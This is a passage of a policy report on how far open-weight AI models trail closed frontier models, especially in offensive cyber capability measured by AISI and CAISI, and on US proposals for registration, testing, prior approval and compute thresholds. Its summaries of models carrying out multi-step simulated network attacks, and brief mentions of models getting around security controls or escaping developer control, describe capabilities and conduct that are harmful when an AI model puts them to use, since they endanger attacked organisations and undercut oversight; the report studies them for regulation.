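General indexes mix harmless skills with dangerous ones, while a license would usually be meant to control the dangerous ones. The most detailed public measurements of a dangerous skill are for cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far open models trail the frontier in this skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

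The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience to suitable for experts with ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

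The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. AISI built simulated networks that an attacker must work through step by step. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of cyber capability even when it came out. GLM-5.2's lag on this network therefore fits the headline range, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind.

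AISI gives the networks less weight because it has fewer of them than short tasks. A model may also stall because it cannot follow a plan over many hours, even if it has the technical skill for the next step. The networks have no defenders or alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, reached a similar figure using a different method. It measured models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, open models trailed by about 5.7 months. That task length has also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed models could.

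Both open and closed models have since improved. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

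GLM-5.3 was out by September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and they claim that the two models share a kind of ability, which doesn't require equal scores. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a cyber version of the ECI to place GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months before, which would be earlier than Mythos Preview's announcement.

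Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, however, reports a November test in which two open models did at least as well as all five closed models. The security company A Security built new web applications with 14 planted flaws and ran the seven models inside its own attack software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Because the applications were new, no model could have seen them in training. But those scores amount to 13 and 12 flaws, so the top two models were only one flaw apart. None of the closed models came from Anthropic. The test also left out much of the planning that an attack requires, because the software gave each model a list of leads to follow up.

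### What makes the figures too low or too high

The measured lag can vary widely with the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on its developer's benchmarks, five on AISI's short cyber tasks, eight on CAISI's suite and more than seven on "The Last Ones". Most known biases make the published lag too short, but a few make it too long.

**Tuning to benchmarks makes the lag look shorter.** Developers can train a model on material that resembles a well-known public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Edwards and Emberson cite evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and suggest such tuning as a plausible reason. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The problem is probably worse for small models, so estimates of the lag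 for models that run on consumer hardware need a larger correction.

**Holding frontier models back from release also makes the lag look shorter.** Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. An index that relies on published benchmark results may miss such a model or date it late, and so measure open-weight models against a weaker frontier than the real one. This matters most for dangerous skills, because they are a common reason for holding a model back.

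**The lag varies by skill.** CAISI's table shows this, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly, compared with four months on the general index. An average over many skills can therefore overstate the lag in chemistry and understate it in hacking, or the reverse. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

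**Inference budgets matter because models do better when they can work for longer.** Lyptus found that raising the budget from two million tokens to ten million lengthened the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A test with a small budget may therefore understate a closed model's advantage on long tasks. Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out price, and open-weight models are often cheaper. At AISI's prices, one 100-million-token attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. For attackers who can afford many attempts, the practical lag may be shorter than the measured one. For a person with one graphics card, it may be longer, because the card limits how many tokens they can generate in a day.

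**Poor test conditions can make open-weight models look worse than they are.** Outside testers often run them through hosting companies, and a bad setup can lower their scores. *How far behind are open models* mentions this as a possible reason for part of the gap on private tests. CAISI guarded against it by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it rented and reproducing one of the developer's results. AISI did not specially tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

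**Dependence on distillation makes the current lag a poor guide to the future lag.** Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling closed models, although several of them deny it. If the belief is right, open-weight models stay close partly because their developers can copy from closed ones. The lag would then lengthen if closed developers blocked distillation or kept their best models private. Distilled models also have narrower skills, which may make the lag look shorter than it is. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why that model did poorly at building attacks.

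### Whether the lag is shrinking

Differences between methods are larger than the changes from year to year, so only figures produced by the same method can show a trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, a small change given that using a different statistical rule moves the estimate by two months. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months in mid-2026. That is better evidence of a narrowing gap, though it rests on a few models. AISI adds that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

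The lag has fallen over a longer period. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully match it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses other organizations' data, also describes the gap narrowing over two years to between four and eight months. Most of this fall seems to have happened by early 2025, and the general lag has shown no clear trend since.

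The latest figures conflict. On 3 December, Raschka's tracker put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the frontier. A week earlier, Tom's Hardware had reported that the model scored 47 on the current Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Both may be right, because Raschka keeps the index fixed so that models from different years stay comparable, while Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added, so they may be close to the frontier on older skills but further behind on newer ones.

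Tom's Hardware also reports that tighter US rules on renting chips and stronger defenses against distillation could widen the lag to nine months. It cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured such a widening.

A lag that stays the same in months can grow in capability. A four-month lag was a gap of 2 points when the frontier rose by 6 points a year, and it is a gap of 4.7 points at 14 points a year. If AI progress speeds up again, open-weight models could fall further behind in capability while remaining four months behind.

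### Which lag a regulator needs

A regulator has to match the lag to the decision, because the general figure of four months answers few practical questions directly.

| Decision | Lag that matters | Nearest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How long defenders have to prepare | From the first frontier model with a dangerous skill to the first open-weight model with it | Cyber: 4–7 months (AISI), 6–7 months (Barry) |
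| Whether to refuse a particular release | From the best open-weight model already available to the new one, in the dangerous skill | Needs a fresh test each time |
| Whether to exempt models that run at home | From the frontier to a model on consumer hardware, in the dangerous skill | 6–12 months in 2025, on general benchmarks only |
| Whether domestic developers can afford to slow down | From the domestic frontier to the best foreign model | About 8 months (CAISI), 6.5 months (80,000 Hours) |

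The short end of the range is the safer assumption for preparation, since defenders who finish early lose little. AISI is referring to defenders who can use the most capable closed models themselves. Their preparation time starts when they get access, which may be well before or after the public release.

Deciding whether to refuse a release requires comparing the model with open-weight models that are already available. In July 2026, for example, the added risk from publishing Kimi K3 depended on how much more capable it was than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models mattered only for judging how dangerous the next releases might be.

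The national comparison has become part of the argument over slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A better measurement will not settle whether to slow down unless the government first says how large a lead it would need.

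The evidence is weakest for models that run at home. Epoch AI's consumer study covers general knowledge and reasoning, while the cyber studies cover models that mostly need a data center. None of them measures how long a dangerous skill takes to appear in models that run on a laptop, and an exemption for small models depends on that figure. AISI could measure this with its existing method by running the same 70 tasks on compressed models that fit on a single graphics card and repeating the test with each new release.

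## Choosing between registration, testing and prior approval

A government that expects open-weight models to acquire a dangerous skill a few months after frontier models do has to decide what to require of developers before then. Several American proposals from 2026 require less than prior approval. Others require it but differ on who decides and what the developer may do while waiting.

### The range of requirements

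The table lists six requirements, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Requirement | What the state learns | What it can forbid | Once the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who is developing or releasing which models | Operating unregistered | The state knows where a model came from but not who has copies |
| Published safety plan | How the developer intends to test and protect its models | Breaking the plan, if the law makes it binding | Promises to monitor users or withdraw the model lose their effect |
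| Voluntary testing | Results for the models that developers submit | Nothing | Defenders may have had a warning |
| Mandatory testing | Results for every covered model | Releasing an untested model | Defenders have had a warning, but the developer may have published despite a bad result |
| Approval before release | Test results and whatever else the application requires | Releasing a model without permission | The state can no longer usefully withdraw its approval |
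| Court order to stop a release | Whatever evidence the government gathers for its case | One particular release | The order can bind the developer and hosting sites but does not reach private copies |

For a closed model, mandatory testing and prior approval differ fairly little, because the developer can still restrict the model after release if testers find a danger. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. This worked because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. Testing can keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation only if the results arrive before publication and someone has the power to stop it from being published.

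A court order is the most coercive measure in the table, but in ordinary cases it leaves developers freer than prior approval does, because they can release a model without the state's permission unless the government persuades a judge to stop them in time. Uploading a model takes hours at most, so a court-order system can only prevent the publication of weights if developers also have to announce their releases in advance.

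### The licensing proposals of 2023

Altman presented his plan for a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He also asked that new rules not hold back smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers, so the plan included some kind of exemption by size from the start.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a more detailed case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons for regulating frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and models can spread quickly through publication, copying or theft. They proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting duties so that regulators could see what developers were doing. Regulators could enforce the standards with penalties or by requiring a license to deploy frontier models, and perhaps to develop them. Because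 a published model cannot be recalled, Anderljung and colleagues advised caution about publishing the weights of any model that might be dangerous.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, published a short framework for legislation in September. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep its license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework named GPT-4 as an example of a covered model and had no separate provision for open weights. By 2025, models that fit on one gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, so they had already passed GPT-4. A licensing threshold fixed permanently at GPT-4's level would by now cover models that run on home computers.

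President Biden chose a weaker requirement. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, who held the weights, what measures protected the weights, and the results of safety tests, but it did not require them to get permission. For open weights, the order only started a consultation. After that consultation, NTIA advised the government in 2024 to monitor open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty.

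### The voluntary scheme of 2026

The Trump administration returned to testing after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws. In May the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change of approach. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary scheme with these steps:

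1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence, and other agencies develop a classified set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
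4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the scheme as a legal basis for making developers get a license or any other advance permission from the government. This limit applies to the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. This wording plainly covers publishing open weights, although the order never mentions them. Drafters of an actual licensing requirement could use the same four terms, because a bill that refers only to "deployment" could lead to a dispute over whether a developer has deployed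 a model by uploading it without running it.

Officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August but did not publish it, so the public knows its contents only through people who attended or were briefed. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without defining either term. It excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), gave a practical reason for the exclusion, saying that a scheme based on voluntary cooperation was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

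The exclusion looked temporary almost immediately. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). On 12 August WIRED reported a plan to include them once they matched the most capable closed systems, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) and a Russian account, *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), relayed the story. The Russian account adds that WIRED expected the change within months and that the government had not yet published a revised text, threshold or list of models.

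There appears to have been no official announcement of the extension by early December. The White House could have made the change privately, since the framework was still secret in September, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose results or even participation. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its Astra model. As far as the public record shows, open-weight models remain outside the framework.

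Adding open-weight models to the scheme would require more than a new definition. According to Axios, a model under review stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and logs of who does. These precautions make sense for a file that will remain secret, but an open-weight developer would secure the file for 30 days and then release it to everyone. The scheme is also designed around an intermediate stage in which only trusted partners have the model. Open-weight developers can skip this stage, though they could choose to add it, which would give defenders some time to prepare.

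### Making the review compulsory

Of the American proposals described here, the American AI Security Act comes closest to a license. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

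If the government misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, and the risk is tolerable for a closed model because the developer can still make changes if the NSA finishes late. For an open-weight model, a missed deadline has the same effect as an irrevocable approval. A bill could allow the government more time for open weights, or require an explicit decision before a developer publishes them.

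MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no special rule for open weights. The bill requires a review before "initial release", which would seem to cover publishing them. It also requires a new review when a developer deploys a substantially modified model. It is less clear how this would work for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can substantially modify the model in an afternoon. If each of those people counts as a developer, the NSA would face more reviews than it could carry out. If none does, a model could pass review with its safeguards in place and circulate without them a week later. Testing the model with its safeguards already removed would avoid much of this problem.

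The bill would probably not lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models, since both would wait up to 60 days. Its benefit is that the government would learn what a model can do up to two months before the public gets it. It would also need cooperation from foreign developers, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out in its analysis of the June order that submitting a model to an American intelligence agency may raise security concerns in the developer's own country.

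On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that would depend on a model's capabilities. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's proposals as common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, monitoring for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), written notice when a model gets around security controls, and "gates" that a model must pass before deployment. The list has no separate item for open weights. Several duties, such as monitoring and incident reporting, depend on the developer still running the model. Of the duties that concern the finished model's behavior, mainly the testing and the gates would still protect people once the weights were public. The proposal's effect on open-weight models therefore depends heavily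 on who decides whether a model has passed, which Stanciuc's summary does not specify.

### Powers to stop a release

Other proposals would let most releases go ahead and give the government a power to intervene in the worst cases.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in June 2026 by Republican representative Jay Obernolte, combines continuing duties with an emergency power. Developers would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and carry out safety assessments. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers internal use, an order could take effect before an open-weight model is released, while the developer still holds the only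 copies.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader power. Reuters reported in September that their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The main dispute is over who runs the safety tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. The negotiators had published no text, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. How the draft would treat open weights is unknown. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies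 with models advanced enough for the bill to cover, and all three keep their strongest models closed.

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company shared privately with members of Congress in October, would require the government to go to court before halting a model. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes developers' duties to test models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model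 escaping its developer's control.

All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this clause after its suspension in June, although a single accountable authority could also benefit the public. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

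The government would struggle to meet the standard of proof for open weights. When a closed model is dangerous, the government can often point to what the model is doing or what its users are attempting. The harm from published weights may come months later, from a stranger who has removed the safeguards, and a judge may not regard that as near-term or even foreseeable. A law granting a similar power could let the judge consider that publication is irreversible, and the harm a modified version could do, when deciding whether to stop a release.

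The two arrangements also differ in what happens during a lawsuit. Under the Senate draft as reported, a blocked model would presumably stay blocked while the company sued. Under Anthropic's, the developer could publish the model until the judge ruled, unless the court temporarily blocked the release first. A few weeks of availability matters little for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw if it loses, but an open-weight model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

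| Proposal | Can the government stop a release? | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | No | Excluded on 4 August; extension planned but not announced |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations or the deadline passes | No special rule reported |
| OpenAI's proposal | Possibly, through gates before deployment | No special rule reported |
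| FRONTIER Act | Yes, by the commerce secretary's emergency order | No special rule reported |
| Senate draft | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Unknown; no text published |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, if a federal judge agrees | No special rule reported; small developers exempt |

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring. No developer can do that for weights it has published, so the bill could indirectly ban publishing weights, depending on how it defines a company's own systems.

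### Whether a license protects large firms

The most common political objection to licensing is that it helps the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, raised it in October 2025 when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear as a strategy of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. He said this was hurting startups. Kapoor and Narayanan reason similarly when they warn that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies.

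The economic argument against licensing is fairly strong. Much of the burden of complying with a license, such as lawyers, secure facilities and weeks of waiting, is about the same for a small company as for a large one. Open-weight models also hold down the price of closed ones. The Manhattan Institute explains in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Dille reports that the Business Software Alliance also lists lower costs among the benefits it wants Congress to preserve. A license that kept strong open-weight models off the market would remove some of this pressure on prices and benefit companies that sell closed models.

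Some of those companies are asking for mandatory rules. Dario Amodei wants compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, and the exemption of open-weight models in August was a setback for him. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Defenders of open weights have interests too, including Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips and develops open-weight models. Since both sides stand to gain, their motives are a reason to examine each proposal's design, but they are weak evidence of whether it would work.

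The voluntary scheme already shows some of the effects that critics expect from a license. Companies that officials did not invite in August knew nothing of the rules. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), critics say the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Ropes & Gray warns that choosing trusted partners could create a tier of companies with preferential access to the best models, and that a voluntary standard can become one that companies feel obliged to follow. Secrecy and official discretion cause these problems, and a license could make them worse or, with public rules and a right of appeal, reduce them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes published criteria for trusted partners and testing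 by government-funded research centers that don't depend on developers' money.

An independent regulator would not necessarily solve the problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Straits Times reports that companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. These companies know the technology best, but the largest would probably have the most influence.

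The usual reply to Sacks is that small developers can be exempted. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework, on which its bill is based, would apply only to companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A new company would be exempt until it was well established.

Exempting small companies works reasonably well for closed models, because a company with little revenue usually has few users and so a limited ability to do harm. It works badly for open-weight models, where the number of users is unrelated to the developer's income. A company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a leading system, give away the weights and still fall under the exemption's limits. Distillation reduces the development cost further. An exemption by size would therefore leave out some of the releases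 that most need a license, while still requiring one for a large company's closed model, which the company could correct at any time.

Basing the duty on what a model can do, as OpenAI proposes, closes that gap but brings back the burden on small developers. The state could take on most of that burden by testing models at its own expense. Running the tests can be inexpensive. Ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 at AISI's simulated company network cost about $850 at the prices AISI paid. Building the test environments and employing people who can interpret the results costs far more, but the state can spread those costs across every model it tests. The wait would still hurt a startup more than Google, which is a reason to screen quickly and keep long reviews to the few models that raise concerns.

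The American government is not yet equipped for this. Its civilian testing center, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If a license depended on a center that size, small developers could end up waiting behind large ones.

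The Manhattan Institute would use testing to increase competition. AI companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the institute would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. It concedes that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The plan would apply only to companies that want the exemption, so it could supplement a license but not replace one.

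Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, raised a different objection at a conference in August, saying that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, The Straits Times reports. That would be a serious problem for a law that listed specific tests, but a law could instead define the harms and the regulatory powers and leave the tests to an agency, much as the June order leaves them to the NSA.

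### Before the new Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires developers to get permission or submit a model for testing before publishing its weights. State laws impose some duties, mostly for transparency and reporting, and several of the federal proposals would override parts of those laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need there. To override a presidential veto with every member voting, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down and is unlikely to welcome a licensing requirement, so a bill probably needs support from both parties or a form he can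 accept.

The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act will lapse unless the present Congress passes them before it ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is already rewriting it. Politico reports that her version would require more incident reports, add audits of AI systems that help build new models, and override only state laws that are less strict. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her office has also published the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that distinguishes "large" frontier developers from others, so the question of exempting small developers is likely to come up again.

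More ambitious bills are also pending. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate's intelligence committee, proposes testing led by NIST and a ban on software meant to bypass safety controls. Crowell & Moring expects pressure for legislation on frontier models but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Congress also hasn't settled which committees would handle a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one.

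## Drawing the line between models that need approval and models that do not

A government has to say which models its requirement covers, whichever requirement it chooses. It can define them by training compute, by measured capability, or by the developer's size or spending. The European Union and several US states have passed laws that use criteria like these. The laws examined here show how each criterion works and which open-weight models it excludes, though none of them requires permission to release a model.

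| Line | When the developer knows whether the rule applies | Main weakness for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, such as 10^25 operations | Before training starts | Dangerous skills get cheaper to train and slip under the line |
| Measured capability, such as a score on a cyber test | After someone has tested the trained model | Nobody knows which models the rule covers until they have tested them |
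| Size or spending, such as $500 million in annual revenue | Once the accounts for the year are in | A small publisher can reach as many people as a large one |

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate needs only two numbers:

*C = 6 × N × D*

C is the number of operations (FLOP), N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The model does about two of these to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then does about four more to work out how to correct the weights.

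The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain part of the EU's AI Act, use this formula for several small models. Two of them had 36 trillion tokens of training data. For a model with 27 billion weights, the size of Qwen3.8-27B, the same amount of data would take:

*6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion = 5.8 × 10^24 operations*

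The AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, and this model would use only 58% of that. Its developer could continue training to a total of about 62 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of weights the model uses per token. Using the total number of weights instead can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on 36 trillion tokens, the formula would give 2.2 × 10^25 with the 104 billion active weights and 6.0 × 10^26 with all 2.8 trillion. The threshold in California's law, 10^26, falls between the two. The Commission's guidelines use the total number of weights in their version of the formula, but only for dense models. A licensing law should specify which number applies to each design.

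The table gives estimates for five models. Xu and colleagues publish the token counts for Apertus, and the other rows assume 36 trillion tokens.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model like Gemma 4 26B A4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 |
| A model like Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 5.8 × 10^24 |
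| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| A model like Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 |

These figures leave out some of the later training. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission expects developers to count fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, including any answers they discard. They can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 could have used slightly more than 10^25.

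Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. At the peak speed and 50% utilization that the Commission assumes for H100 chips, training the 27-billion-weight model would take about 3.3 million chip-hours. A regulator could compare that figure with the developer's computing bills. At present it mostly has to trust the developer, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

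The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can usually predict before training whether a model will cross it, because they reserve chips for large runs in advance. The AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. For an open-weight model, a regulator could prepare its tests during the months of training, before anyone publishes the weights.

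### How a fixed compute line erodes

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. It combines capability scores with data on how much compute each model used, then separates gains due to better software from gains due to larger training runs.

That number is quite uncertain. The article gives no error range, and the estimate depends on benchmarks that developers can train for. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, which differ partly because they measure different things. Low estimates tend to cover only improvements in the main stage of training. High ones compare the cheapest models that reach a given score at different dates, so they also include gains from distillation and better fine-tuning. The high estimates are more relevant to a regulator of open-weight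 models, whose concern is how cheaply another developer can reproduce an existing skill.

The table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10^25 operations today.

| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it needs a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
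| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

At the sixfold rate, it would take less than four months for the 27-billion-weight model's compute to be enough to reach the capability. A model that small might still be unable to store all the knowledge in the larger one, so the real delay is probably longer.

Distillation gives a model capability that is mostly left out of the official compute count. Suppose a teacher the size of Kimi K3 generates a trillion tokens of private training data for a 27-billion-weight student. This takes about two operations per active weight per token, or 2.1 × 10^23 operations in total, which the student's developer has to count. But the European Commission lets the developer leave out the compute that trained the teacher, which was 2.2 × 10^25 operations on the assumptions above. The student benefits from that training, while its official total rises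 by only 2% of the allowance. If someone has already published the teacher's answers, the developer doesn't have to count that 2% either.

The rule is stricter for a developer who starts from another model's weights, because the compute used to train those weights also counts. Two models derived from the same original in different ways can therefore differ in whether they need approval.

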